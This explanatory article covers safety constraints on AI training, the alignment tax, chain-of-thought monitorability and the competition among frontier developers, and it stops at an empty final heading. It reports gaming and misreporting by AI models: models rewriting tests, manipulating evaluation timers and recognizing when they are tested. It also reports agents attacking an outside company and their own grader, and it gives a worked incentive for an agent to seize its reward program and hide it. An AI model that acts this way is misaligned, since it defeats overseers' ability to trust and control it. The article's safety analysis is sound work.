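# Safety constraints on learning algorithms and the competition between AI developers

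## What a constraint on a learning algorithm is, and what makes it costly

An AI system that answers questions or writes software is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A learning algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers through many small changes. The core of the algorithm is its update rule, the procedure for changing the parameters in response to data or reward.

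Developers can restrict this process for safety. They can limit what the system is rewarded for, how far ahead it learns to aim, and how much one round of training may change it, and they can require its reasoning to stay in a form that people can read. A training constraint is a restriction of this kind on the update rule or its inputs. It may make the finished system weaker, more expensive or later to arrive, which matters because the companies that train the most capable models (the frontier developers) compete with each other. People who study AI safety therefore disagree about whether a company could adopt a constraint strict enough to prevent harm and still compete.

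### How a model learns

Training starts from a number, the objective, that records how well the model is doing. For each parameter, calculus shows whether a small increase would raise or lower that number, and by how much. The full set of these answers is the gradient. A single step of learning moves every parameter a short way in the direction that raises the objective:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

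Here θ stands for all the parameters, J(θ) for the objective, ∇<sub>θ</sub>J(θ) for the gradient, and α for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. The arrow means the new values replace the old. A language model first goes through many such steps in which J measures how well the model predicts the next word of existing text. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows, where J is the expected reward for the model's own behaviour.

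In RL nobody supplies a correct answer to copy. The model tries something, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempt, and the score has to do the teaching. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the resulting update, the policy gradient, in this form:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

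Here s<sub>t</sub> is the situation at step t, which for a language model is the text so far, and a<sub>t</sub> is the action the model took, such as adding the next piece of text. The policy π<sub>θ</sub> is the model's rule for choosing actions, and π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) is the probability it gave to that action. The gradient of the logarithm of this probability is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more likely. Ψ<sub>t</sub> is a score for how well things turned out, often relative to the average. The change in the parameters, Δθ, is proportional (∝) to the gradient times the score, so a positive score makes the action more likely next time and a negative score makes it less likely.

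Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a policy that chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose each action has its own parameter, and the softmax function turns the parameters into probabilities by raising e to the power of each parameter and dividing each result by their total. If the model picks the second action and the grader scores it +1, the gradient is +0.5 for the second parameter (one minus its action's probability) and −0.2 and −0.3 for the first and third (minus their actions' probabilities). With a learning rate of 1, one step changes the probabilities to about 0.14, 0.68 and 0.18. With a learning rate of 0.1, the second action's probability rises only to 0.52. If the grader had scored the action −1, the step with a learning rate of 1 would have cut its probability to about 0.32. Real training repeats this over very many attempts and parameters.

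### Reward hacking

That calculation does not depend on what the second action was. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program, and the three actions are to admit failure, to rewrite the test so that it always passes, and to fix the fault. If the grader checks only whether the test passes, the second and third actions both score +1, and the update strengthens whichever one the model tried. Earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not want is called reward hacking. It is possible because the grader measures a stand-in for the goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the stand-in a proxy reward and describes hacking as maximizing it while bypassing or degrading the intended objective.

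The term covers several behaviours. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, distinguishes between exploiting a learned reward model, gaming visible tests, interfering with the environment in which the code runs, and neglecting any quality that nobody measures. It cites reports by METR, which evaluates frontier models, that some models relied on cached answers or manipulated an evaluation's timer.

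It is less clear how much of this comes from RL. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark, while R1-Zero, its RL-tuned sibling, did so in 13.9%. Both models date from around the start of 2025. The comparison covers one family of models under one protocol, and the survey treats it as suggestive only. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that frontier models hacked rewards in simple gridworlds without any task-specific training, and that further RL did not remove the behaviour. The paper concludes that hacking is a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models, though gridworlds are weak evidence for so general a claim. The two results are compatible, since RL can strengthen a habit that a model already has. If hacking is structural, better exploration or credit assignment within the same scheme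 will not fix it, and the developer has to restrict something.

### Reasoning in words and reasoning in numbers

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. An observer can read the CoT for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to rewrite the test. A model's monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect its misbehaviour this way.

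Text can carry only limited information, however. As *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains, a model first computes a hidden state, a long list of real numbers, and then reduces it to one word from its vocabulary. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the model does this throughout the intermediate steps, reading each word back before computing the next. A method called Coconut instead feeds the hidden state directly back in as the next input, and the model writes only the final answer as text. This is latent reasoning, which some writers call neuralese. It is multi-step reasoning in a model's internal numerical states rather than in readable text.

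According to *Ulterior Motives* (2026), latent reasoning is both more efficient and a safety concern because its internal "thoughts" have no inherent textual meaning. A developer that rules out latent reasoning so that people can follow the model's steps also gives up any efficiency it would have brought. Some staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic share the safety concern and signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper whose subtitle calls readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". Keeping reasoning readable might require interventions during training, according to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025).

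### Where a constraint can enter

A developer has six main places at which to restrict the process.

- **The reward:** which behaviour earns a score, and which behaviour loses one.
- **The horizon:** how much later rewards count towards the score of an action taken now.
- **The size of a step:** how far one update, or the whole course of RL, may move the model.
- **What the grader may see:** the final answer alone, or the reasoning that led to it as well.
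- **The architecture:** whether the model may carry out long reasoning without writing it down.
- **Changes after release:** whether the weights stay fixed or go on learning from use.

Several of these are ordinary settings that engineers adjust for reasons unrelated to safety. The horizon is one. RL textbooks define the return, the quantity that training tries to raise, as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

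where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.729 of its value. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the training is myopic. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers who train language models on human preferences normally set γ to 1, because they score a whole answer as a single unit.

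Limits on step size are just as familiar. A widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares the new probability of an action with the old one and stops rewarding increases beyond a set margin. With a margin of 20%, it would stop rewarding increases in the probability of the second action in the example above once that probability passed 0.60, whereas the unrestricted step took it to 0.68. Another limit, once standard, is the KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy made before RL began. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that KL penalties have become less common as training has shifted towards reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and that many developers of reasoning models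 switch them off entirely.

One type of grader, an outcome reward model, learns to predict whether the final answer is correct. Another, a process reward model, scores each step of the reasoning. Scoring the steps can catch bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer. But it also influences how the model writes its reasoning, which a developer who relies on reading that reasoning may want to avoid.

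Training constraints affect what a model learns, whereas safeguards added to a finished model leave its parameters unchanged. A filter blocks some of what goes into the model or comes out of it, and a usage rule tells customers what they may do. A model that learned to rewrite tests still has that tendency under either safeguard. Developers commonly use both kinds of protection, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes how they combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that one layer may catch what another misses. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests and also screen requests once the model is deployed.

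AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* describes the usual approach to safety as a loop in which a company builds a product, evaluates it, and then releases it or sends it back. A faulty brake line is of little concern to the public until the car is on the road. A training constraint, by contrast, applies before there is anything to evaluate, and its costs arise in building the model itself.

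### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the usual name for the lost performance and the extra money or time involved in building a system safely rather than by the cheapest available method. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry describes two extremes. With "No Tax", the safe system loses nothing, so there is no reason to build an unsafe one. With "Max Tax", making the system safe removes all of its performance. The tax can even be negative, as *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues, if the safer method also produces a better product.

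Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, calls a system cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run than its rivals, performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well, and date-competitive if it arrives no later, or not much later. A safe method can pass two of these tests and fail the third, so a single figure for its disadvantage hides what a competing company most needs to know, which is how it would lose. Which failure would make it lose depends on how the competition unfolds. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first system past a certain level improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage, and a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price loses if it takes 100 days longer. In another, AI systems spread through the economy over decades, and the date matters little compared with price and quality.

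He applies the same test to impact regularization, a proposal to make AI systems deliberately avoid large effects on the world. He expects it to be cheap and fairly quick to build. It might do well in the slow economic scenario and badly in a struggle between great powers, where an adviser that avoids large effects is of little use. He offers these guesses to illustrate the distinctions, but they also show why the disadvantage a constraint creates for a developer depends on the kind of competition the developer faces.

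Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made a similar division in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* and gave rough figures. He measures lost performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If a safer model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match its rival, the tax is 100%. For development, he guessed that the alignment work on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. For time, the same sequence of steps took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three once the tools existed. These figures come from the first years of commercial language models, and Leike warned that the techniques behind them would stop working on more capable systems. His point about markets does not depend on the figures. He thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive because customers can switch suppliers easily.

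A developer can accept a much higher tax on AI systems it doesn't sell. Leike gives the example of systems that do safety research for the company that built them. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's budget before any tax, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to 11%. The research systems have no customers who could switch to a competitor, and the company may be able to afford the extra cost.

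### The question

Most constraints come in degrees. A KL penalty can be heavier or lighter, and a horizon shorter or longer. Let s stand for how strict a constraint is. There is some lowest strictness, s<sub>min</sub>, below which it fails to prevent the harm it is meant to prevent, and some highest strictness, s<sub>max</sub>, above which it costs more than a developer will accept. The constraint is of practical use only if

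$$s_{min} \leq s_{max}$$

so that at least one setting is both strict enough and cheap enough. The dispute is over whether such settings exist.

Even on the same task, constraints can differ in how much useful learning they prevent, as an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) illustrates on a small scale. A model trained by RL to write code could supply its own testing function, and an empty function that always passed earned the same maximum reward as a correct solution. Without any constraint, 49.8% of the model's responses under one of the prompts exploited the loophole while giving a wrong solution. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but largely by preventing useful change of any kind, and accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the model before RL. A developer that wanted the gains from RL would have had little reason to use that setting. The paper's own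 method, a different form of regularization, also suppressed the cheating and was designed to preserve the gains in accuracy.

Both thresholds change. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with separating two responses to the tax, reducing it and finding ways to pay it. Both responses raise s<sub>max</sub>. More efficient techniques allow a stricter constraint for the same sacrifice, and agreements or persuasion make developers willing to sacrifice more. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes nearly the same distinction, between better safety techniques and a larger "safety budget", and then describes where it fails. A company that adopts safety measures to satisfy regulators, the public or its own staff will choose the ones that satisfy them, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most for a given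 sacrifice. The most such a company will accept depends partly on how visible a measure is and who favours it, so an effective constraint that requires little sacrifice may still go unused.

Some constraints can hardly be adjusted by degrees. For example, a developer mostly either keeps or drops a rule that all long reasoning must appear as text. Keeping the rule means giving up whatever latent reasoning would have added. That loss is small while latent reasoning offers little, but it could become large if latent reasoning comes to offer much more, even if the rule stays the same.

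## The view that useful constraints can be made cheap

Some researchers regard the conflict between safety and competition as mainly a research problem. They argue that developers will adopt a safe training method without much persuasion or regulation if it costs almost nothing extra. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI in the late 2010s, made this argument early and set a demanding standard for success.

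He describes two responses to the alignment tax, paying it and reducing it, and this view relies on reducing it. According to LessWrong's summary of his position, researchers can do so either by speeding up work on algorithms that are already easy to align or by making commonly used algorithms easier to align. For training constraints, the first approach might mean improving models that reason in text until latent reasoning would add little. The second might mean keeping RL as it is and building a grader that is harder to fool.

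### From competitive pressure to a cheap method

Christiano observes that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system, for example by building a spreadsheet instead. The important question is how much they give up by doing so. Without rivals they could accept giving up a lot, and he has called competitive pressure "in some sense" the only reason there is a problem. People whose property was perfectly secure could develop AI as slowly as they liked. In practice, whoever develops technology faster tends to end up with a larger share of the world's resources. He adds that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without any competition, because people also want to be richer next year.

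A developer that alone adopts a safe but less efficient method will therefore be overtaken, and the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Regulation could prevent this, but Christiano expected enforcement to be difficult within one country and harder between countries, because a country that held back its own industry might fall behind a less careful one. He thought society would accept some loss of efficiency for safety. But the larger the loss, the harder it is to get everyone to agree to it, and research can reduce the loss.

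He thought that how people behave, including how much they invest in safety and whether they reach agreements, accounts for more of the uncertainty about the outcome than research does, but that research is easier to increase. Ten per cent more technical work in advance would be very cheap, while an equally large change in how people behave would be an enormous project.

The standard he set for a safe method is that it should produce systems as capable and efficient as the best that anyone could build by any means. It should not need much more data or computation, and it should not restrict the designer's choice of techniques. He also gave a more exact version. If C is the cost of a system and T(C) is the extra cost of aligning it, the share spent on alignment should shrink towards zero as systems become more powerful and C grows:

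$$\frac{T(C)}{C} \to 0$$

If T grows with the square root of C, a project 100 times as large spends 10 times as much on alignment, and a share of 10% falls to 1%. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives some reason to think the development cost of alignment could behave this way. Leike guessed that aligning a language model ten times larger than GPT-3 would have taken about the same effort. His estimate of 5% to 20% of GPT-3's development cost would then fall to 0.5% to 2% for a model that cost ten times as much. He also noted that companies in practice put more effort into aligning their larger models, because the larger investment justifies it.

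Christiano's standard rules out some training constraints. He argued that a proposal that forbids a technique is clearly not competitive in general, and that it is very hard to know how uncompetitive it will be. A ban on latent reasoning has this problem because nobody knows how useful latent reasoning will be in five years. The view therefore applies better to constraints on the reward than to constraints on the architecture.

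Leike's separation of lost performance, development cost and delay gives researchers three different costs to reduce. The first version of InstructGPT did worse than its predecessor on some tests of translation and question answering. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text from the model's original training into the later stage. Developers can also confine an expensive method to the tasks that need it. If a model has to make four attempts at a tenth of its tasks, its computing bill rises by 30%. (Leike puts the figure at 40%, but those tasks would have needed one attempt anyway.)

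### Constraints that improve the product

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, considers a negative tax better than a tax of zero. Its ideal is a method that removes the danger and improves capability so much that nobody could compete without it.

The essay's main example is RL from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and RL trains the original model towards answers that score well. This made models less toxic and turned systems that continued a text into assistants that responded to questions. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, even when the prompt gave GPT-3 examples to follow. Leike cautions that this comparison leaves out refusals and content restrictions, which can make a model less useful.

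The effect of alignment training on capability seems to depend on model size. The essay quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which reported that the company's alignment training improved the capabilities of large models but somewhat reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. If that pattern is general, experiments on small models will overstate how much capability large models lose. The essay also points out that all the leading developers adopted human feedback, including some that seem to care little about alignment.

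Preventing reward hacking can pay for itself in the same way. A customer who wants a program repaired gets nothing useful if the model rewrites the test instead. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, "loves hacking test cases". A company that sells coding tools has a commercial reason to remove that behavior, whatever it thinks about long-term risk.

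Readable reasoning spread because it improved performance. A model does only a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so writing out intermediate steps lets it compute more before it answers. Researchers introduced the technique in 2022 to prompt models to solve harder problems, and OpenAI built it into training with its o1 model in September 2024. Being able to monitor the steps was a side effect. If latent reasoning becomes better, developers will abandon readable reasoning for the same reason they adopted it.

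The essay also cites o1 as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and capability. It reports a fourfold improvement on a jailbreak resistance test. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Developers who rely on reading that reasoning may still prefer not to score it.

Whether a tax is negative depends on which models are compared. One commenter on the essay observed that people who judge answers reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and doubted that a model trained for helpfulness alone would be any less capable. Suppose a raw model scores 60 for usefulness, a model trained to be helpful and harmless scores 80, and a model trained only to be helpful scores 82. Training for both raises the score by 20 points compared with the raw model, but lowers it by 2 compared with the helpful-only model, which a competitor could sell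 instead.

The essayists replied that human feedback inherently improves both alignment and capability, and that it did far more to the raw version of GPT-4 than add a few refusals. This is a fair defence of the technique as a whole, but it does not show that a competitor would lose anything by keeping the technique and dropping the part that drives customers away. The essayists also accept that some trade-offs would remain even after a technique had improved both alignment and capability.

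### Safety that buyers cannot see

Models trained with human feedback sold well because users could notice the improvement in a short conversation, but users cannot notice that a rare failure has been prevented. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, or about a thousand times in a billion, and a constraint that prevents this makes every task 1% more expensive. A customer who runs a thousand tasks has about a 0.1% chance of encountering the failure but pays the extra 1% every time, so a supplier without the constraint looks cheaper and just as safe.

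The harm may also fall on someone other than the buyer or seller. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation. OpenAI had prompted its models to attempt advanced attacks and had switched off the filters it uses in its products, so the incident is weak evidence about how those products behave. But it does show that a developer's choices can harm an outside company.

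Customers find it even harder to account for failures that a model hides. Leike writes that Anthropic found one set of training data had made Claude Opus 4.5 much better at recognizing when it was being tested. After the company removed the data, the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Anthropic could examine the model's internals to estimate how much this awareness affected its results, but an ordinary customer cannot.

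Restrictions are easier to see, and customers may dislike them. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of DALL·E 2, an image generator OpenAI launched with safeguards that blocked some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer safeguards and more users. Leike notes that the products differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not explain the gap in users.

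A constraint may also be cheap because it restricts very little. If developers adopt it willingly, its strictness is evidently below s<sub>max</sub>, the most they will accept, but it may also be below s<sub>min</sub>, the least that prevents the harm. Human feedback may be an example, since even *The case for a negative alignment tax* says it probably won't scale to more advanced systems. People also disagree about what human feedback is supposed to achieve. *Position*, a 2026 paper on the competing meanings of "AI alignment", argues that a measure can promote alignment in one sense and undermine it in another. For example, training a model to give answers people like might satisfy someone who wants a helpful assistant but worry someone who fears the model will learn to hide what people dislike.

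Christiano answers this objection by requiring a method to do more than compete. It must also be secure, so that it holds up even in the worst circumstances, and scalable, so that it keeps working as learning algorithms become more powerful. A constraint that lets a system compete only because it is weak fails both tests. He concedes that perhaps no method can pass them, but he would want researchers to find out why before settling for less. Others in the field have objected that such a search could take years without producing a clear answer, while a less rigorous method might have been safe enough in practice.

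Defenders of a negative tax hope to find methods in which safety and capability cannot be separated. They suggest, for instance, designing systems that consider how their decisions affect others. Such a system might cooperate better with its users and also be less inclined to harm people. If removing the safe part would ruin the product, buyers would pay for the safety without needing to see it. That would meet the objection, but the essay describes the idea as speculative.

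A company can also advertise its safety. Time's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the way his company competes can start a "race to the top", and that the company has accepted voluntary constraints to that end. Fortune titled a section of its profile of Anthropic "Safety leads to sales". A reputation for caution may well attract business customers, but it is a poor guide to rare failures, because customers who cannot observe those failures cannot tell whether the reputation is deserved.

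Leike proposes using methods with a high performance tax on in-house research systems, which don't have to compete for customers. He thought a tax of ten or even a hundred times might be acceptable there, depending on how much work the systems had to do. Delay would still matter, because developers would have to slow down or pause if alignment research fell behind. The performance tax would also compound if it rose sharply with each generation of models.

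### Support for the view in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent evidence for this view comes from Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Anthropic tests its models by having another AI system place them in tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown that they could prevent by harming people, and a further model judges their behavior. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5 (November) was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.5.

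Anthropic achieved part of this with modest additions to its usual training. To stop models from turning against people in situations like the shutdown test, its researchers added example data, RL prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. The behaviour fell to almost zero with Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there as of January 2026. Leike concludes that "simple interventions are very effective". He also calls the measurement very imperfect, and it can capture only misbehaviour that the auditing model provokes and the judge recognizes.

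Others have become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that developers can learn from repeated failures, since no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. In February 2025, *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* had already made the case for a negative tax to policymakers in Washington, many of whom thought AI policy was too focused on safety.

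According to Transformer, Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, said in December 2025 that safe systems are possible but that companies will not build them without regulation, because the systems need to become millions of times safer.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has written that the risk could fall to 7% with international coordination and substantial investment in safety. Both men think the risk depends heavily on how much effort and money people are willing to put into safety.

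The people closest to the research don't regard it as finished either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher writes that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but that alignment is still a hard problem. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 461* that developers need better alignment techniques before they can be confident about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He welcomed Sequent, a new organization that plans to do alignment research at scale, partly because its independence would let it raise the alarm about the leading companies.

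Leike explains how his optimism could prove wrong. Researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models do. Anthropic spent much of 2025 on methods for supervising difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, and made little progress. If the simple interventions stop working on models whose actions people cannot follow, and the replacements require large sacrifices, the view will be wrong about the systems that matter most. Christiano's ratio would show the problem earlier, because the share of resources that alignment requires would rise from one generation of models to the next.

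A more direct test of the claim of a negative tax is whether a developer can remove the safety and keep the capability. Leike thinks it would be fairly easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as intelligent. If he is right, safety and capability improved together in current models without depending on each other, and a competitor could still have capability without safety.

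## The view that costly constraints are needed and must be shared

Other researchers, and by 2026 several heads of AI companies, accept that cheap constraints help with current models but doubt that these will be enough for much more capable models. They expect those models to need constraints that are too costly for one company to adopt unless its rivals do the same. If they are right, developers will have to adopt the constraints together, or governments will have to impose them.

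On this view, the minimum strictness that works, s<sub>min</sub>, rises with capability because failures do more damage and are harder to spot. The maximum strictness a developer will accept, s<sub>max</sub>, stays low as long as customers and investors can move to a competitor. An agreement or a law can raise s<sub>max</sub> by imposing the same constraints on competitors.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, supports the first half of this argument with the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them, though the damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is a guess, but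 the argument depends only on the weaker claim that the same fault does more harm in a more capable system.

### A ban on one kind of agent

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose the clearest example of a very costly constraint in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a *Science* article whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They would ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build one. A long-term planning agent chooses between plans according to how well each serves a goal over a long period. RL with a distant horizon is one way to produce such an agent, so the ban would in effect constrain a whole class of training methods.

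Their reason is that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape human control, whatever its goal. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at each step for doing its job. It could instead spend five steps taking over the program that issues the rewards, earning nothing, and then collect 2 at every step. Over ten steps, both plans earn 10. Over 100 steps, honest work earns 100 and the takeover earns 190. If the agent looks ahead indefinitely but discounts later rewards, the takeover is the better plan whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.87. People would try to stop the takeover, so the agent also has a reason to hide it from them.

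The main objection is that a ban on the whole class goes too far. Regulators allow companies to sell aircraft and medicines that pass tests, and could presumably do the same with agents, keeping only the dangerous ones off the market. Cohen and colleagues reply that tests are unlikely to reveal dangerous tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent, because an agent that expects to gain by deceiving people later has good reason to behave well while being tested. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, refers to "AI systems that cannot be safely tested". Regulators would therefore have to act before such a system exists, so Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and controls on production.

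The Hugging Face attack bears on both the objection and the reply. Agents under evaluation targeted their grader, much as the article would lead one to expect. But the behaviour was discovered, so those agents did not conceal it well enough to fit the article's description. Regulators therefore have to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable" without relying on tests of the agents themselves. Controls on resources are a rough substitute, since two systems trained with equal computing power may differ a good deal in how far ahead they plan.

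The ban would also be expensive. A developer that obeyed it alone would give up any product that has to manage a long project by itself. Few companies would do that voluntarily while their rivals could still sell such products.

### Why a developer will not pay alone

A small example shows where voluntary restraint gives out. Take two developers, and count everything in millions of dollars a year. Operating a constraint costs a developer 4. Each developer that leaves it out creates a risk of accidents that costs both of them 10 on average, through lawsuits and lost trust in the industry. A developer that adopts the constraint while the other does not also loses 12 in sales to the other. The first developer's results are then:

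| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer adopts** | −4 | −26 |
| **Developer does not adopt** | +2 | −20 |

The developer is better off by 6 without the constraint, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both leave the constraint out and each loses 20. If both had adopted it, each would have lost only 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the frontier developers.

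The result depends on the 12 in sales that a developer loses by adopting the constraint alone. If that loss were only 3, the constraint's total cost would be 7, less than the 10 it saves the developer, and each developer would adopt it voluntarily. So the view that research can make safety cheap enough is correct for some constraints, but not for those that cost a lone adopter more than they save it, even if the two developers together, or the public, would gain a great deal.

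Evidence from real markets offers some support for this. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for new DNA techniques, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The article concludes that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. Two cases are weak evidence, but the AI companies' position is closer to Boeing's, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both trying to establish dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

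### Matching the mechanism to the size of the tax

Some shared constraints may not need a treaty. Delaney, Guest and Araujo (2025), in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, propose a rule for one case, the monitorability tax, the part of the alignment tax that comes from keeping a model's reasoning readable. They recommend voluntary agreement when this tax is small compared with the benefit to society, domestic law when it is larger, and an agreement between countries when it is very large.

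To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose the developers in one country spend $100 billion a year running their models, and readable reasoning cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident by 5 percentage points. Readable reasoning would then be worth $50 billion a year.

If readable reasoning adds 2% to a $100 billion bill, it costs $2 billion. A developer that breaks a promise to keep reasoning readable saves little relative to that bill and risks embarrassment, so a promise may be enough. The industry already has norms of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish tests of how monitorable their models are and that, "all else equal", they avoid training a chain of thought to "look nice". The phrase "all else equal" allows a developer to stop when keeping the norm becomes expensive.

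At 25% the cost is $25 billion, still half of what society gains. A promise would now be hard to keep, because a developer that switched to latent reasoning could cut its prices by up to a fifth. The tax is well above the 10% that Leike thought might already be prohibitive. A domestic law would impose the cost on every developer in the country, but foreign developers could still undercut them. The law would survive only if the country's models were good enough, or its market closed enough, to withstand that competition.

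Now suppose latent reasoning becomes so efficient that readable models cost four times as much to run, a tax of 300%. No country would want to bear that alone while another country's companies did the same work for a quarter of the price. But the rule also requires comparing the cost with the benefit, and here the cost is $300 billion and the benefit is $50 billion. On these figures, the world should give up readable reasoning. A treaty would make sense only if the accident it helped to prevent would do more than $6 trillion of damage. Advocates of treaties generally have an accident of about that size in mind, and the strength of their case depends on how good their estimate of the risk is.

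The rule is sensible, but it is hard to apply in time. The uncertainty Christiano saw in any ban on a technique applies here too, and the first company to build a good latent-reasoning model will have a reason to oppose the law. Laws and treaties also take years, so a government that chooses its mechanism based on the size of today's tax could act too late if the tax grows quickly. As a partial remedy, Redwood Research has proposed that companies regularly report how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, with outside verification. Companies currently fall short of even more modest disclosure. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends four indicators of how well monitoring works, and its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them covered all four.

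The benefit is uncertain too. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post by one of the report's co-authors, says the report focused on architectures without a chain of thought because a model's internal states are very hard to interpret, and adds "(so far)". If researchers learned to read those states, readable text would matter less, and the case for an expensive agreement to preserve it would weaken.

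### What the employees asked for

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, as well as employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) made a copy of the list on the day of publication, which has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), the total had reached 1,224 by the next day, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement.

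The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. They reasoned that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, but the statement did not call for one in July.

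That wording allowed people with different views to sign. Someone who doubts that the brakes will ever be needed can agree to build them, and so can someone who would use them immediately. Axios reports that the signatories explicitly acknowledged that no single company was in a position to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the language, and spoke of a need to pace AI "as the models get more capable". Within two months, Amodei had gone further than the text he signed and called for progress to slow immediately, but he has rejected the full stop that some signatories want.

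### Amodei's three steps

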